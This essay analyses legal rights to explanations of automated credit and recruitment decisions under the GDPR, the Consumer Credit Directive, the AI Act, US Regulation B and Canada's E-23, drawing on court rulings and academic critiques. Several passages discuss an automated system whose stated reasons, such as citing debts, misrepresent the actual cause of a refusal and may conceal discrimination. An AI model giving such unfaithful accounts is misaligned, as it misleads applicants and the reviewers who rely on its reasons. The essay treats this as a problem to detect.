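The Court suggested a counterfactual showing how far different personal data would have changed the result. The legal commentary presents this as part of what the agency must explain. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is worded more cautiously, saying that such information "could in particular be appropriate". A lender can probably choose another form of explanation if it lets the applicant understand which data affected the result and how.

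A counterfactual about a credit score may not tell a person what would have changed the final decision. *Explaining Credit Scores*, an analysis of the judgment, points out that CK faced two automated steps. The agency calculated a score, and the operator then arguably compared it with a minimum. Only the score was before the Court. The agency could have told CK how the number of credit cards affected the score, but CK would also have needed to know the operator's minimum to work out whether having fewer cards would have secured the contract.

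The agency also argued that its logic was a trade secret. The datenschutz notizen article *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* discusses Section 4(6) of the Austrian Data Protection Act, which as a rule excluded access that would compromise such secrets. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The lender's software vendor could therefore have to show a judge its limit of 60 without publishing it. The applicant would depend on the judge, or an expert the judge appoints, to notice any problem with the limit.

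### When a score counts as a decision

The right CK relied on covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A credit agency could try to avoid it by arguing that it only supplies a number and the lender decides. The CJEU had dealt with this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor assessment from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ the score and outlined its method but would not reveal how it weighted the data.

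The Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant could have nobody to ask, because the agency would deny making a decision and the lender would say it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case then returned to the German court, which had to decide whether a national exemption allowed the practice.

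"Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold. If staff sign every refusal but almost never depart from the vendor's score, the score is probably the decision. If they approve a third of the applicants above the limit after reading the files, the lender can reasonably argue that people make the decisions. The lender's records of past approvals, and of what staff saw when making them, would be the best evidence either way.

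### Three rights and two duties

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive largely avoids this argument. Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) has applied whenever a credit check "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. A directive works through national legislation, so the consumer would rely on the version in force in their country.

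Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, finds the directive clearer than the GDPR about when the right applies, but just as vague about what the lender must say. The directive's wording could cover anything from a bare statement that the lender used an AI system to formulas showing how the model transformed the applicant's data.

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a third right, against organisations that base a decision on the output of a "high-risk" system, a category that includes systems for credit scoring and recruitment. *Déjà vu?*, a comparison of the two laws, notes that the GDPR requires an explanation of the logic involved, while Article 86 requires one of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit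 Directive applies instead in credit scoring. Article 86 could matter more to someone turned down for a job by a recruiter who read an AI system's ranking before making their own decision.

The AI Act also contains duties that would help an investigator check an explanation.

| Provision | When it applies | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A fully automated decision significantly affects someone | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and consequences | 25 May 2018 |
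| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit check involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond and a review | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects someone, in their view for the worse | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with uncertain effect before December 2027 |
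| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | An organisation supplies or uses a high-risk system | Automatic logs, which both organisations keep for at least six months | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and recruitment |
| AI Act, Article 13 | An organisation supplies a high-risk system | Instructions and enough transparency for the user organisation to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and recruitment |

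The loan applicant was refused in March and complained in November, so the six-month minimum for keeping logs would not have helped. Banks keep these logs under financial services record-keeping rules, which may require a longer period, but a recruiter could lawfully have deleted its logs by then. None of the logging and transparency duties gives the applicant a right to see the records.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

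The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contain the logging and transparency duties, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The regulation did not change the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive, so a refused borrower can already demand an explanation. But the AI Act does not yet require the lender to keep the logs that would show whether the explanation was true.

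It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. It is outside the postponed sections, so read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. An employer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 would not cover anything before then. A rejected candidate could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses in the Act's Annex III, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had meant to.

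Some systems will remain outside the rules even after that date. The Act will cover most high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities have to comply by August 2030. A private recruiter that keeps using an older product could therefore avoid Article 86 for years. How often this happens will depend partly on whether replacing a product's language model counts as a significant design change.

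Public authorities will have better access to evidence than the people affected. The Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office order companies to give access to their systems, explain them and retain documents. For products built on general-purpose models, this power mainly applies when one company or group supplies both the model and the product. A national authority would normally supervise the lender's vendor, which rents its model from another company. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents through that authority, so they could investigate whether a system penalised parental leave across thousands of applicants.

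### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle an applicant who is refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal, whether a person, a formula or a language model made the decision. The lender must either send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. The lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

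The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, which makes faithfulness a legal requirement. If the letter gives the applicant's debts as the reason, but the lender refused because of the eight months without work, the letter is wrong even if the reason sounds sensible. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of employment" can be enough, although it is less informative than the counterfactual that the EU's Court suggested.

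The commentary also accepts two ways of picking the main reasons from a points-based scoring system. The lender may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who narrowly passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 10 | 18 | 30 |
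| Employment | 5 | 20 | 22 |
| Credit history | 20 | 22 | 25 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, this applicant is 15 points short on employment and 8 short on debts, so employment is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 17 and 20, so debts are the main reason. Either answer complies with the law. With only three factors, the lender would probably mention both, but the commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so a lender with 30 factors could produce two different lists that are both lawful. This is the problem of choosing a baseline for feature attribution, and the regulators settled it by allowing either choice.

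A language model does not assign points to each factor, so the lender has to find the reasons for a decision another way. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. The agency can withdraw this guidance, but the Act and the regulation would still require lenders to give reasons.

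### Canada's rules for models

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025. When the guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027, the supervisor will expect federally regulated banks and insurers to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, review models before using them and monitor them afterwards. The guideline covers AI models and models from outside suppliers.

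Under the guideline, a bank should understand a model well enough to justify using it, which is close to what Kroll wanted from organisations that deploy such systems. A refused customer has no right to an explanation. A reviewer who ran test files with and without career breaks could find the lender's problem before anyone was refused. An individual explanation in the American or European style comes only after a refusal, and goes to someone who sees only one case. But a bank with a well-reviewed model can still refuse an applicant because of an error in their file, which the applicant is better placed to spot.

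### Explaining a process and explaining a model

Much of what EU law requires to be explained concerns the process around a model. Górski quotes guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities. Under these guidelines, an organisation should explain which categories of data it used, why they are relevant, how it builds a profile from them, and how it uses the profile in the decision. The lender could meet most of this by briefly explaining that its software added a credit report to the application, a language model gave the file a risk score of 62, and the software refuses any score above 60. If the lender had kept the March system, it could add that the same file scored 55 without the employment gap.

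The "principles actually applied" are the hard part to explain. In a points-based system, they are the points. Nobody wrote any for the language model, so the lender can only report patterns it has measured. For example, it could report that adding an eight-month gap to 1,000 test files raised the score by four points on average. This is useful, but it describes what the model tends to do and may be wrong about this applicant.

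Courts have disagreed about whether a general description is enough. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* surveys disputes before courts and data protection authorities over the scope and content of the right and the interests they must balance against it. According to Górski, an appeal court in Amsterdam required only the weight of each factor across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. But in the SCHUFA case, the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, wanted the reasons for the individual result as well. Górski illustrates the difference with a model in which income carries half the weight overall, but credit history decides a particular case. The CK judgment supports requiring an individual explanation, because it refers to what the company actually did with that person's data.

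*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match those the AI Act requires of an explanation. It notes that a legal explanation need not be tailored to each recipient and may cover more than causes. Such a ranking can help a lender choose a method, but a method with suitable properties can still give a false explanation of why a particular loan was refused. Existing methods rarely come with a reliable estimate of how likely this is, which is a serious gap where the law requires accurate reasons.

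Rerunning the complete system gives a firmer answer about a suspected cause, such as the employment gap, but helps less when nobody knows which of 200 facts in a file mattered.

### An accurate explanation of a wrong decision

CK's right to an explanation exists so that people can contest decisions, but most explanation methods are poorly suited to that purpose. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from "recourse", in which a person accepts the decision and asks what to change. "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified" is useful for recourse, but the applicant can't tell from it whether the lender should have approved them with their existing debt.

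They describe the lender's decision as a comparison:

approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here x̃ is the information the lender has recorded about the applicant, p̂ is the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, and τ is the minimum chance the lender requires. Suppose τ is 0.80 and the model's estimate is 0.76, so the lender refuses the loan. The recorded information could be wrong, or the estimate could be wrong for someone with those characteristics. Even if both are right, this applicant might have repaid the loan, as 76 in every 100 such people would.

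An applicant might find it absurd that $1,000 of debt separates a refusal from an approval, and argue that two such similar people should get the same answer. If so, the lender made a mistake about one of them, but it may have been the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues show that other popular methods have the same weakness. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. If it shows that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances, the complex model is probably wrong somewhere near this case, but its estimate for this applicant could still be accurate. Anchors, which looks for facts that are enough to produce a given result, can reveal a bad rule without showing that the rule gave this applicant the wrong answer.

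Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. The first is an incorrect entry. If the lender recorded parental leave as unemployment, and correcting this raises the estimate from 0.76 to 0.84, the lender can no longer justify the refusal. The second is strong evidence that the model never used, such as a signed contract for a permanent job. The third is disagreement between models that are equally well supported. If the lender could just as reasonably have deployed a model that approves this applicant, the refusal depended on an arbitrary choice.

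The GDPR arguably already gives people some rights to evidence of problems such as incorrect entries and disagreement between models. The case is strongest for incorrect entries, since people have the right to see their data and have it corrected. It looks weakest for disagreement between models, because CK's right is to an explanation of the procedure the agency actually applied, which did not include models that nobody deployed. An applicant also cannot produce evidence of disagreement alone, because training comparable models requires the lender's data.

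### Compliance without understanding

Górski objects more broadly that when a bank gives customers the output of a technical explanation method, the result may be a "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance with no practical effect. Studies that Górski took part in support this concern. Lawyers saw passages in which software had highlighted the words that mattered most to a model's classification. They were unsure how to interpret the highlighting because they were used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument. Another study found a similar reaction among tax lawyers. A loan applicant is unlikely to understand such output better than trained lawyers do.

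Górski says the law should require a justification instead. Philosophers distinguish how someone reached a conclusion from the grounds that support it, and a justification gives the grounds. A bank would set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them to the refusal. Górski compares the bank to a judge who consults an expert witness. The judge usually follows the expert, but cannot justify the judgment simply by reporting that the expert had decided.

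*An uninterpretable right* draws a bleaker conclusion from the same mismatch, calling explanation rights "reassuring but ultimately misleading". It argues that legal explanations assume causes that people can understand and reasons that justify the result, and that most machine-learning systems cannot meaningfully provide either. This goes too far on causes, since a rerun can show whether a sentence affected the output. But the paper and Górski have a strong point about justification, because reruns cannot show that an employment gap is a good reason to refuse someone a loan.

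Under Górski's proposal, a bank could write an excellent justification that had nothing to do with the decision. The applicant's debts really are 45% of income, and a 40% limit is easy to defend. If the model refused because of the career break, a letter citing the debts would be plausible but unfaithful. It could also conceal discrimination, for example if the break was maternity leave.

One safeguard is to check whether the lender applied the same justification in other cases. If it had approved 30 of 40 applicants with debts above 40% and no career break, the debt limit would not be its real policy. A court or regulator could run this check from past decisions without examining the model, but an individual applicant could not.

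### The comparison with human decision-makers

Human decisions are opaque too, and the law has long dealt with that. Nobody expects a judge to disclose which neurons fired, as Górski remarks, or how the judge's mind wandered during the hearing. The law requires reasons that others can examine, a chance to be heard, and someone to appeal to. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), by a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, recommended holding AI systems to a similar standard of explanation as people for the time being. It found that this should generally be feasible, though sometimes onerous, because some explanations are harder for AI systems to give than for people, and others are easier.

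The comparison between a model and a loan officer holds well for what an applicant is owed. An officer's explanation, like a model's, may be made up afterwards, but a reviewer can still reject the refusal because the facts are wrong or the reasons are bad. The reviewer can check the facts and judge the reasons without a map of the officer's brain or the model's activations. The comparison also holds for procedure, since a person at the bank with the authority to overturn a refusal can correct a machine's mistake as well as they can correct a colleague's.

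However, it works only if someone has their own reasons to offer. Górski cites the American case *Loomis*, in which the courts accepted that the COMPAS risk tool was secret where the decision had a separate rationale. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials suspected families because an automated tool had flagged them, and could give no other grounds. A bank employee who passes on the model's score has no other grounds either, even if a polished letter goes out under the employee's name.

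The comparison with a human loan officer also fails because a model's stated reasons don't bind anyone. An officer who cites debts can be cross-examined, reminded of last week's approvals and disciplined for lying, and knows this when writing the letter. A language model faces none of these consequences but the bank does, so the reasons need to be the bank's own. A model can also spread a bias more widely. One officer's dislike of career breaks affects that officer's applicants, who might have done better with another officer, whereas a model can apply the same bias to every applicant at every lender that uses it.

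In one respect, the law could reasonably require stronger evidence of the reasons for an automated decision than for a human one. A lender that has preserved its AI system can remove one sentence from an applicant's file, rerun the decision and see within minutes whether it changes. People's accounts of their own reasons are usually accepted because nobody can return a loan officer to an earlier state of mind and run the same test, but that justification does not apply to the AI system.
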